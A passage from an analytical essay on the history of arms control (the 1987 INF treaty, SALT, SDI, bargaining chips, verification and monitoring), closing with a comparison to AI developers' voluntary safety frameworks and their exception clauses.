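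The January date shows that Gorbachev was not the reason the talks resumed. It does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted zero, which happened later and in stages. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton trace those stages through Soviet records in a chapter of the book that Gassert and colleagues edited. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted an agreement that did not cover British and French missiles, but only as part of a package that also limited American work on missile defence in space. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that time was running out to sign anything with Reagan, and the Politburo, the main Soviet decision-making body, separated the agreement on missiles in Europe from the package.

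In April Gorbachev went further and agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet Union had tested only to 400 km, below the treaty's minimum of 500. The concession was a little smaller than it looked, since Soviet officials knew that a modified SS-23 could fly about 600 km. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, normally attended such meetings, but Gorbachev let him join only after making the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". He lost his job at the end of May, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. A Soviet leader who deferred to the defence ministry would hardly have signed these terms.

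The American missiles still mattered to Soviet political and military leaders. In October 1986 Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet officials put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts said 15 to 20. In 1985 the General Staff had secretly drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, which would have removed the Pershings and left the Soviet Union with its larger conventional forces. Soviet officers who supported the 1987 treaty did so mainly because it got rid of the Pershings.

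On the other hand, Chernyaev's diary for January 1986 says Gorbachev understood that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If Chernyaev was right, Gorbachev was trying to free the country from the cost of the arms race rather than acting out of fear of an attack, and the missiles in Europe were a good place to start.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that material pressure, from changes in how the world economy organised production, influenced Soviet policy far more than earlier accounts had allowed. They doubt that new ideas were the main cause. On that view, another Soviet leader might also have sought cuts, though perhaps later and on harder terms. Cooper suggests that the burden of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, which is possible but hard to test. He acknowledges that recent scholarship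 questions whether the arms race broke the Soviet economy.

Moscow probably wanted a trade because of the American missiles, but Gorbachev was the reason it gave up so much. For 16 months after the first deployments, his predecessors agreed to talk again but offered nothing new on the SS-20. If Gorbachev had taken office with no American missiles in Europe, the United States would have had nothing of the same kind to give up. He might have cut the SS-20s anyway, since he later accepted very unequal cuts in tanks and artillery, but he would have had less reason to do it in 1987.

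### The Strategic Defense Initiative and START

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on intercepting nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Most of his advisers thought it unworkable or dangerous. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, and others came to see it as a useful bargaining chip, as Beth Fischer recounts in another chapter of the book by Gassert and colleagues. Reagan refused to bargain with it. He wanted to build the system and share it with the Soviet Union to make nuclear weapons pointless.

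At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts in exchange for limits on SDI, which he feared. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the summit ended without a deal.

Soviet fear of SDI then faded. Fischer thinks it had largely gone by the time Gorbachev took office, because Soviet scientists had considered a similar programme in the 1970s and knew how hard it would be. Savranskaya and Blanton put the change in early 1987, which fits Gorbachev's behaviour better, since he was still pressing Reagan about SDI in October 1986. Soviet experts concluded that SDI was unlikely to work soon and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped making an agreement on missiles in Europe conditional on limits in space, and in 1989 it did the same for a START treaty. It received no limit on SDI in return either time. SDI may have helped to bring Soviet negotiators back in 1985,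 since the new talks also covered space weapons, but after that it delayed agreement until Moscow stopped worrying about it.

There is a stronger case that Reagan's other programmes influenced START. His administration built the MX, a large missile with many warheads, and planned to make it mobile by rail. It also developed the Midgetman, a smaller road-mobile missile, while proposing mutual limits on heavy and mobile missiles, where the Soviet Union was ahead. The 1991 treaty contained such limits, and the United States curtailed the MX and cancelled the Midgetman. Cooper concludes that events went exactly as the administration had told Congress they would.

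Woolf doubts that the MX was ever a bargaining chip, because START did not restrict it and she finds no evidence that Reagan's officials planned to cancel it. The timing also makes it harder to credit the buildup for advancing the talks. American defence spending rose by about a third between 1981 and 1986, but the talks began to progress only after it had levelled off. Negotiators then spent years working out how to count the new American weapons. The cancellations came in 1991 and 1992, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and the United States had much less use for either missile.

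The United States finally agreed to scrap the MX in START II, which it signed with Russia in January 1993. In return, Russia promised to give up all its heavy missiles. According to Woolf, Russia accepted the terms because it was weak and poor, and came to resent them as NATO expanded and American missile defence continued. START II never came into force. Russia withdrew in 2002, kept its heavy missiles and began to develop a replacement that can carry ten warheads.

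### Weapons that the United States would not trade

During SALT, American negotiators could have offered to give up multiple warheads while the Soviet Union still had none that could strike separate targets. Instead, each government proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment and required on-site inspection of Soviet missiles. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment without any inspection. Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, counts the failure to ban these weapons among the agreement's main shortcomings in *SALT I* (1978). Kissinger might have been planning to drop the inspection demand later as a concession. Garthoff thought this would have been a bad plan, because Washington gave Moscow no reason to believe that it wanted a ban.

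Once the United States had tested the new warheads, a ban became much harder, because satellites and other remote sensors could detect a test but could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. The Soviet Union matched the technology about five years after the first American deployment, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Nitze had raised that danger with Nixon in November 1969. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, says Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move, and calls the decision "self-defeating".

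Cruise missiles began as a bargaining chip but did not remain one. Kissinger supported a long-range version in 1973 partly as something to trade in the next round of SALT. By January 1976 The New York Times was reporting a conflict over them within the American military as well as with the Soviet Union. In a 1977 essay, "Bargaining Chip or Defense Bargain?", quoted in a blog post by Arms Control Wonk (2010), Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defences against cruise missiles, money it would otherwise spend on offensive weapons. This gave Moscow a reason to offer major concessions for a ban and the Pentagon an equally good reason to refuse one.

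The Pentagon's view mostly prevailed. In 1977 Carter cancelled a new bomber and chose to put cruise missiles on old ones, which made the missiles hard to trade away. The United States gave up only the ground-launched version, in 1987. NATO had tied that version to an offer to negotiate from the beginning, while the air force and navy had made plans that depended on the air- and sea-launched versions.

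### Does the strategy defeat itself?

While the cruise missile was still in dispute, Bresler and Gray (1977) criticised building weapons for negotiation in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. Garthoff cited their article the following year and agreed that the pursuit of chips could obstruct arms control and feed the arms race. Hayes (1974) had already set out an argument for why this would happen in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, which discussed SALT and the talks on cutting conventional forces in Europe. In both, the United States said that it wanted lower force levels and would accept nothing less than equality, while using weapons programmes as chips.

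Hayes points out that a rival will concede nothing for a bargaining chip that looks worthless, so a government must fund a new weapon steadily and defend it in public. As it does so, officers and contractors come to depend on the programme, and other people become convinced that the country needs it. Similarly, an official who wants to trade ageing bombers has to keep explaining why they are indispensable, and soon no politician can give them up.

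The demand for equality then leads the rival to prepare bargaining chips of its own. If two sides are level and one gives up a real weapon in exchange for a chip, it falls behind, so negotiators end up trading one side's chips for the other's. Hayes's example is the 1974 agreement to limit each side to one missile-defence site, when neither planned to build a second. Such trades leave existing forces unchanged, and any chip left out of the agreement, as multiple warheads were left out of SALT I, adds to them. Hayes proposed that the United States make modest cuts first, for instance by phasing out old B-52 bombers, and publicly challenge the Soviet Union to match them.

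Hayes's argument describes the 1970s well but fails as a general rule. The 1987 treaty followed both a demand for equality and a bargaining chip, yet it eliminated 2,692 missiles. Hayes assumed that the two sides would start level and that neither would accept a worse position. In 1987 the Soviet Union started ahead and agreed to destroy more missiles than the United States did. Because the limit was zero, the two sides also had no need to argue over how to define equality.

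Cooper argues for building more weapons because he infers from the Cold War that a side with a lead will negotiate seriously only when it expects to lose that lead. Moscow rejected Johnson's freeze when the United States was ahead. In the early 1980s Moscow supported a freeze, but Reagan opposed it because he believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. Cooper wants the United States to build just enough to convince Russia and China that neither can gain a lasting advantage. His proposals include adding 25 to 50 warheads to existing missiles after the New START treaty's expiration in February 2026, while offering both countries a treaty with equal ceilings.

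The worked example from the second section supports part of this reasoning. In that example, both sides accept an equal split only while each has between about a 34% and a 66% chance of winning. A laggard that raised its chance from 20% to 40% by building would make the leader willing to sign. If the laggard kept building until its chance reached 70%, it would refuse instead. In principle, limited racing can therefore produce an agreement, provided that the laggard stops in time and the leader does not respond by building more.

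Rivals often responded by building more. The Soviet SS-20 programme gave Moscow a clear advantage, but it brought American missiles to Europe instead of Western concessions. American multiple warheads likewise led to Soviet ones. Cooper's list of successes leaves out such cases. His advice also suits Russia better than China. Beijing has said that its forces are far from equal to the American and Russian ones and that it is not ready to negotiate, so a larger American arsenal would widen the gap and leave China further from feeling ready.

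### When a chip works

A chip seems to work when the rival believes that the weapon is coming and fears what it would do, and when the owner would really give it up. The five American programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Would the United States have built it? | Did Moscow fear it? | Would the United States give it up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Doubtful after the 1969 vote | Somewhat | Yes, apart from one or two sites | Low limits for both sides and a five-year launcher freeze |
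| Multiple warheads | Yes | Yes | No | No ban, and a Soviet equivalent within about five years |
| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles | Yes, and by 1983 it had begun | Yes | Yes | Both sides destroyed all such missiles |
| SDI | Increasingly doubtful | Yes, until about 1987 | No | No deal in 1986, then Moscow dropped its demand |
| Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | Yes | Yes | No | The United States kept them |

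Only the missiles in Europe met all three conditions, and even then the treaty took eight years and a new Soviet leader. Safeguard had some effect despite weak support in Congress because Moscow already wanted limits on missile defence. The American battleship programme of 1921, which Congress might not have funded either, also led to a limit. This suggests that a rival with its own reasons to settle will accept a bargaining chip even when its funding is doubtful.

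The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the owner was willing to give up the weapon. That willingness is also the hardest condition to maintain, because each year of funding gives more people a reason to keep the programme. NATO dealt with this by announcing its offer to negotiate and its planned deployment on the same day, four years before the first missile arrived. The same condition would apply to American controls on AI chip exports to China, which can win a concession from Beijing only if Washington is prepared to relax them.

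## What else decided the date: monitoring, crises, or the age of the weapon?

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the governments that capped battleships also considered limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Relative strength can't explain the difference, because the balance of power was the same whichever weapon they discussed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difference depends on monitoring, and on how much a government must reveal to prove it is complying.

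### Proof of compliance and exposure to attack

Arming is a costly way to settle disputes that rivals could settle by bargaining. States spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016, or $2.7 trillion by Coe and Vaynman's figures, yet they rarely agree to spend less. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states.

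Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore think a deal requires inspectors to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

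In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another watches it and could respond with war or a build-up of its own. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the total value that the deal creates. *G* is what the cheat gains by having the weapon instead of being punished, *k* is the cost of one period's work, and *δ* is the weight that both states put on the next period. The left side is the reward that the cheat would expect to lose, and the right side is what it would expect to gain.

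Suppose *δ* is 0.9, the deal is worth 1, success is worth 4 to the cheat, and each period of work costs 0.1. The deal then needs the following chance of detection:

| Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | Lowest chance of detection at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 61% |

A weapon that takes a long time to build needs almost no monitoring. The stakes also matter. Raising the value of successful cheating from 4 to 8 raises the figure in the middle row from 21% to 65%. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden bombs would change the balance far more under a ban.

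When spies and satellites are not likely enough to catch cheating, a deal also needs inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On their account, rivals fail to agree because inspectors also learn other things.

They test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better monitoring could have prevented.

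Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. On captured tapes, senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

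Between the wars, battleships were easy to monitor because they took years to build in open shipyards. The British Admiralty told ministers in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or measure their guns. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, and Allied officials had already supervised German disarmament closely enough to satisfy even the French. But Britain refused inspection of its own forces because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France found out, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

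The comparison between ships and aircraft is the strongest of Coe and Vaynman's tests, because the governments and the balance of power stay the same while the difficulty of monitoring changes. But easy monitoring only made a limit possible, and governments also had to want one. Cruisers were also easy to see in a shipyard, yet the naval powers did not cap total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

The 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe needed inspectors because satellites could lose track of mobile launchers. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final terms confined continuous monitoring to one missile plant in each country. The Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had concluded that the military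 was resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspection largely by what officials said about it. However, a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can always cite secrecy as its objection. Internal British papers and the Iraqi tapes reduce this problem, but there is less evidence of Soviet thinking.

### Counting launchers from orbit

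Satellites let each superpower check on the other without asking permission. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. By September, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

Missile silos suited this kind of counting. Digging one took many months, the work was visible from above, and a finished silo could not move. Missile submarines came from a few known shipyards. Missiles could sit unseen in a warehouse, so the 1972 negotiators capped launchers instead. Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the National Academies, each side would check the other using "national technical means of verification". The phrase was a euphemism for methods that included spy satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*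 explains. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

Satellites were less useful for judging what was inside a silo. According to a declassified file from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, limits on the number of launchers are easier to monitor than limits on the type of warhead. Three days before the signing, Brezhnev and Kissinger were still arguing about silo size. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," Brezhnev said, according to a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that, and the larger SS-19 soon proved him right. The two governments therefore recognised parity in 1972 based on what their satellites could count.

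Coe and Vaynman argue that the Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 but accepted one in 1972 because satellites had improved. The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Egel and Vaynman (2021) date the introduction of satellite surveillance to the 1970s in their War on the Rocks essay, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, but American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze. The pictures later became more detailed and more frequent.

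The freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 would have stopped missile production and sent inspectors to factories, whereas the 1972 agreement did neither. Satellites are a good explanation for why the 1972 agreement could do without inspectors, but a weaker one for the eight-year wait, because the Soviet Union also caught up in missiles during those years.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no shared system of oversight. They consider these agreements fragile, but on Coe and Vaynman's account, some needed no inspectors because each side could monitor the other on its own.

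Wan and colleagues also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman argue nearly the opposite, that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The treaty on missiles in Europe supports their view, since the two governments negotiated its inspections out of distrust.

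### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. Khrushchev's first offer to settle took about 12 hours to reach Washington and get through decoding. Three agreements followed within a year:

- 20 June 1963: the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.
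- 5 August 1963: they and Britain signed the partial test ban.
- 17 October 1963: the UN General Assembly, with both superpowers' support, called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

The hotline has the clearest connection to the crisis, because it fixed something that had gone wrong during the crisis. The test ban's connection is weaker, since Khrushchev had turned down much the same terms two months earlier. The crisis probably made him more willing to accept an existing offer. Bonin describes the 1963 measures as placing extremely limited constraints on either side.

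None of the three agreements capped missile numbers. The Cuban crisis may have delayed such a cap, since Soviet leaders were determined afterwards not to be so far behind again. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. But Moscow had planned part of its later missile build-up before the crisis, so the crisis can't explain all of it.

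Other crises produced no limits. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the new border while the Soviet Union, which had resumed nuclear testing, was still setting off weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites, but the two countries did not agree to limit their nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet intelligence. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks a few weeks later.

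Bonin's dissertation divides the history of nuclear rivalries into 37 periods, one for each pair of leaders who dealt with each other for more than a year. He scores how hostile each period was and whether the rivals had adopted, or were keeping to, mutual rules on restraint or openness about their nuclear weapons. Counting from his table allows a rough comparison. Rivals had such rules in six of the ten most hostile periods and in ten of the other 27. Bonin concludes that hostility can create an opportunity for modest agreements, though rarely for ambitious ones.

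Hostility alone was not enough to produce an agreement. The periods when Johnson and then Nixon faced Mao Zedong score the same for hostility as the period when Kennedy faced Khrushchev, yet Washington and Beijing reached no arms control agreement. The United States did not formally recognise Mao's government at the time, and there was no draft treaty to sign. By 1963, in contrast, the Americans and Soviets had been discussing a test ban for five years. A crisis can push governments to sign something that diplomats have already prepared, but it can't easily produce the draft, and it doesn't give either side a way to count the other's missiles.

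### Banning a weapon before anyone relies on it

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that it may be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it. They cite successful bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. Koubi's model gives a related reason to act early, since a state that has just made a breakthrough has little reason to give it up. In the case of missiles with multiple warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union had an early chance to agree and let it pass:

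| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1968 | The United States first flight-tests two missiles whose warheads can strike separate targets, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. The Soviet Union tests a missile with three warheads that it cannot aim separately. |
| November 1969 | The SALT talks open. |
| June 1970 | The first Minuteman III missiles enter service. |
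| March 1971 | The first submarine with Poseidon missiles goes on patrol. |
| May 1972 | SALT I freezes launchers and leaves warheads unlimited. |
| 1973 | The Soviet Union first tests warheads that can strike separate targets. |
| 1975 | The first Soviet missiles of this kind enter service. |

The best time for a ban was before the tests of August 1968, because each side could detect the other's tests and neither would have trusted an untested weapon this complex. When the talks opened, the United States had already been testing for 15 months. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that both sides stop deploying strategic weapons. Minuteman III entered service two months later.

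The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the extra warheads threatened Moscow's few missile defences. But the 1972 treaty on missile defence greatly weakened this reason for having the extra warheads.

The heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, eventually carried up to ten warheads, so the 308 deployed had enough to aim nearly three at every American silo. In the late 1970s, American officials worried that a surprise attack could destroy their land-based missiles. Kissinger had told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world of missiles with multiple warheads.

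The worked example in the second section suggests that the United States should have considered a ban if it had expected its lead to last only five years, because it could have traded the lead while the lead was worth most. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger missed this chance because they misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 suggests that early bans succeed because states have little use for what they give up. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons into orbit or on the Moon. Neither superpower had done so, and neither had much reason to, because a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The treaty let states visit each other's bases on the Moon, but no such bases existed, and it gave states no right to inspect the satellites already in orbit. Both during the negotiations and after signing, the Soviet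 Union tested a missile that travelled part of the way round the Earth in orbit before coming down on its target. The United States decided that this did not break the treaty, since the weapon never completed an orbit.

Lamberth and Scharre also list biological weapons among the technologies that states banned pre-emptively, but both superpowers had built them long before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention has no inspectors, but its members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

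The Soviet Union began cheating almost at once. From about 1973 it built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

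The convention is hard to explain by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so the United States had little chance of detecting cheating. It probably signed anyway because American officials thought a cheat would gain very little. They had concluded in 1969 that germ weapons added nothing useful to a nuclear arsenal, which makes *G* small in the formula above. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. A government that assumes its rival shares its opinion of a weapon may sign a ban with too little monitoring.

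Governments later tried to add inspections. American drug companies lobbied against inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, which ended the negotiations. The companies faced the same trade-off in a commercial form, and it can arise wherever private firms own the sites inspectors would need to visit.

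| Weapon | Who had it at the time | Could rivals check a ban? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Nobody | Hardly | A ban that neither superpower is known to have broken |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The Soviet Union, while the United States was destroying its stocks | Hardly | A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Multiple warheads that could strike separate targets, 1972 | The United States | Yes for tests, but not for warheads in silos | No ban, and Soviet deployment in 1975 |

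The age of the weapon does not explain these results. States banned biological weapons that had existed for decades but did not ban multiple warheads that had been in service for two years. In all three cases it mattered more whether the United States, which led in each technology or was close to leading, still wanted the weapon. Acting early can help, because fewer people want the weapon by then and tests are often easier to see than finished stocks.

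### Does doubt about the rival help?

Vaynman writes that the American and Soviet governments' doubts about each other "likely enabled" the treaty on missiles in Europe, which they signed in December 1987. Three months earlier, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how strictly the treaty should monitor them. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's declining popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

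Vaynman argues that a state has no reason to sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat. It becomes less sure when the rival's leader dies, loses an election or faces riots. Suppose a deal is worth 10 if the rival complies and nothing if it cheats, and that strict monitoring subtracts 3 either way and prevents any greater loss. A state that puts the chance of cheating at 90% expects a net loss of 2, so it refuses. If political upheaval lowers its estimate to 60%, it expects a net gain of 1, so it signs, though it still thinks cheating more likely than not. Vaynman calls this path "risking" and says that states on it will insist on intensive monitoring.

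The other path, "hedging", starts with states that already expect each other to behave. They can rely on unwritten understandings until a political change makes them less confident, then write those understandings down and add light reporting. On either path, a state does not need to know whether the new leader will be better or worse than the old one.

Vaynman tests the argument statistically and with four cases: the 1987 treaty, the Egyptian–Israeli peace of 1979, the Lahore Declaration of 1999 between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. All four followed political change in at least one of the countries. But political change can also end agreements. Indian and Pakistani troops were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir three months after Lahore, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 under a new president.

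The Soviet leadership changes of November 1982, February 1984 and March 1985 are a harder test than the 1987 treaty alone. Each change should have made Washington less certain, but no treaty followed the first two. The third brought in Gorbachev, whose concessions gave the Americans good reason to think Soviet policy had changed, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of good news.

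Egel and Vaynman make a more modest claim, that good relations do not have to come before an agreement. They note that the superpowers signed SALT I during a period of reduced tension but negotiated the 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe amid hostility. The second example is weaker than it looks, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already held two summits before signing the treaty. Better evidence is that the United States signed it despite Soviet cheating on the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union had violated that treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk from the late 1970s, and did not settle the matter until 1989.

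They also reject the idea that states must be roughly equal to agree on limits, citing the Treaty of Versailles and the 2015 agreement with Iran. In both cases a much weaker state accepted limits that its stronger rivals did not. These examples show that unequal deals are possible, but they are weak evidence about rivals that could each expect to win a race.

### How many cases are there?

Bonin's table seems at first to settle the argument in favour of parity. Rivals had roughly equal nuclear arsenals in 15 of his 37 periods, and in 14 of those they had a mutual rule on restraint or openness. They had such a rule in only two of the other 22. If the periods were independent, a match this close would arise by chance about once in 3.7 million times.

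But the periods are not independent. Bonin gives leaders credit for keeping agreements that their predecessors signed, so the Reagan–Brezhnev period gets credit for SALT, although the two leaders signed no arms treaty together. His 37 periods come from seven pairs of countries, or five if Russia counts as a continuation of the Soviet Union. Two of these five rivalries, the American–Soviet and the Indian–Pakistani, had rough parity for much of their history and reached agreements that met his definition. The other three had neither. Chance alone would produce that pattern one time in ten.

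All three rivalries without agreements also involve China. Bonin's data are therefore as consistent with Beijing avoiding such agreements for reasons of its own as with parity leading to arms control. In his own test, parity scores 0.83 as a necessary condition for arms control, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, and no other condition scores higher.

Other studies count differently but have a similar problem. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* uses 22 cases to examine four conditions. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 16 possible combinations and an average of fewer than one and a half cases per combination. Vaynman's set of 225 agreements is much larger, but many of them come from the same rivalries and build on one another, so they provide far fewer than 225 independent tests.

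The causes also tended to arrive together. Missile parity, better satellites and Nixon's opening to China all came in the years before the 1972 agreements. Historians can use documents to see which of these causes officials worried about, but they can't test whether the agreements would have come when they did without satellites.

Comparisons within a single negotiation partly avoid this problem. In 1921–22 governments limited ships but not aircraft, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers but not warheads. In both cases they limited what they could count, although in 1972 the United States also wanted to keep its warheads. These comparisons support monitoring as an explanation of what rivals limit, but they are much weaker evidence about when rivals accept limits.

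The most defensible ranking therefore orders the causes by how often agreements went ahead without them, not by how much each contributed. A way to check compliance comes first for numerical limits, since the superpowers never capped weapons they could not count. Rough parity comes next, but only for limits on the superpowers' main nuclear forces. Crises and political upheaval come lower, because both often passed without an agreement and several major agreements came without a recent crisis. The age of the weapon comes last as a separate cause, because the Biological Weapons Convention came decades late and the superpowers missed the chance to ban multiple warheads.

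Only the first two positions rest on much evidence, and most of that evidence comes from one rivalry. A treaty that capped American and Chinese missiles at very unequal levels would cast doubt on the second position.

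## What have AI companies accepted so far, and what held them back?

Governments can bind AI companies by law, whereas no higher authority could enforce missile treaties on the governments that signed them. Yet in early December 2026, the only standing limits on how fast American developers improved their models were ones the developers had set for themselves and could lift.

### Promises to stop, with exceptions

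In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level that each company would set for itself. Neither agreement included a penalty for breaking it.

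The companies put the details in safety frameworks, policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It said rivals' actions could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and that it would consult governments first.

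Anthropic has since widened this exception twice. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop on its own, and promised to delay development only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

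Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, the duty to stop depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it could lapse once a rival had released something equally dangerous.

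These clauses resemble the withdrawal clauses in arms treaties, but they give rivals less warning. OpenAI only has to make an announcement, whereas the missile treaties required six months' notice.

Legislators have made the frameworks partly binding. California's 2025 law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The state can therefore fine a company for ignoring its framework but not for weakening it. Most leading developers also signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta refused to sign.

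In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to keep their promises. His letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, Meta's promise to "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of critical systems until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that AI had reached that point. Anthropic had already replaced the wording he quoted. OpenAI had just locked down a model called Astra, treating it as having reached the company's critical threshold, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

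### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would, among other things, write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors, arguing that it would probably be good to slow the technology down. But it said a slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped.

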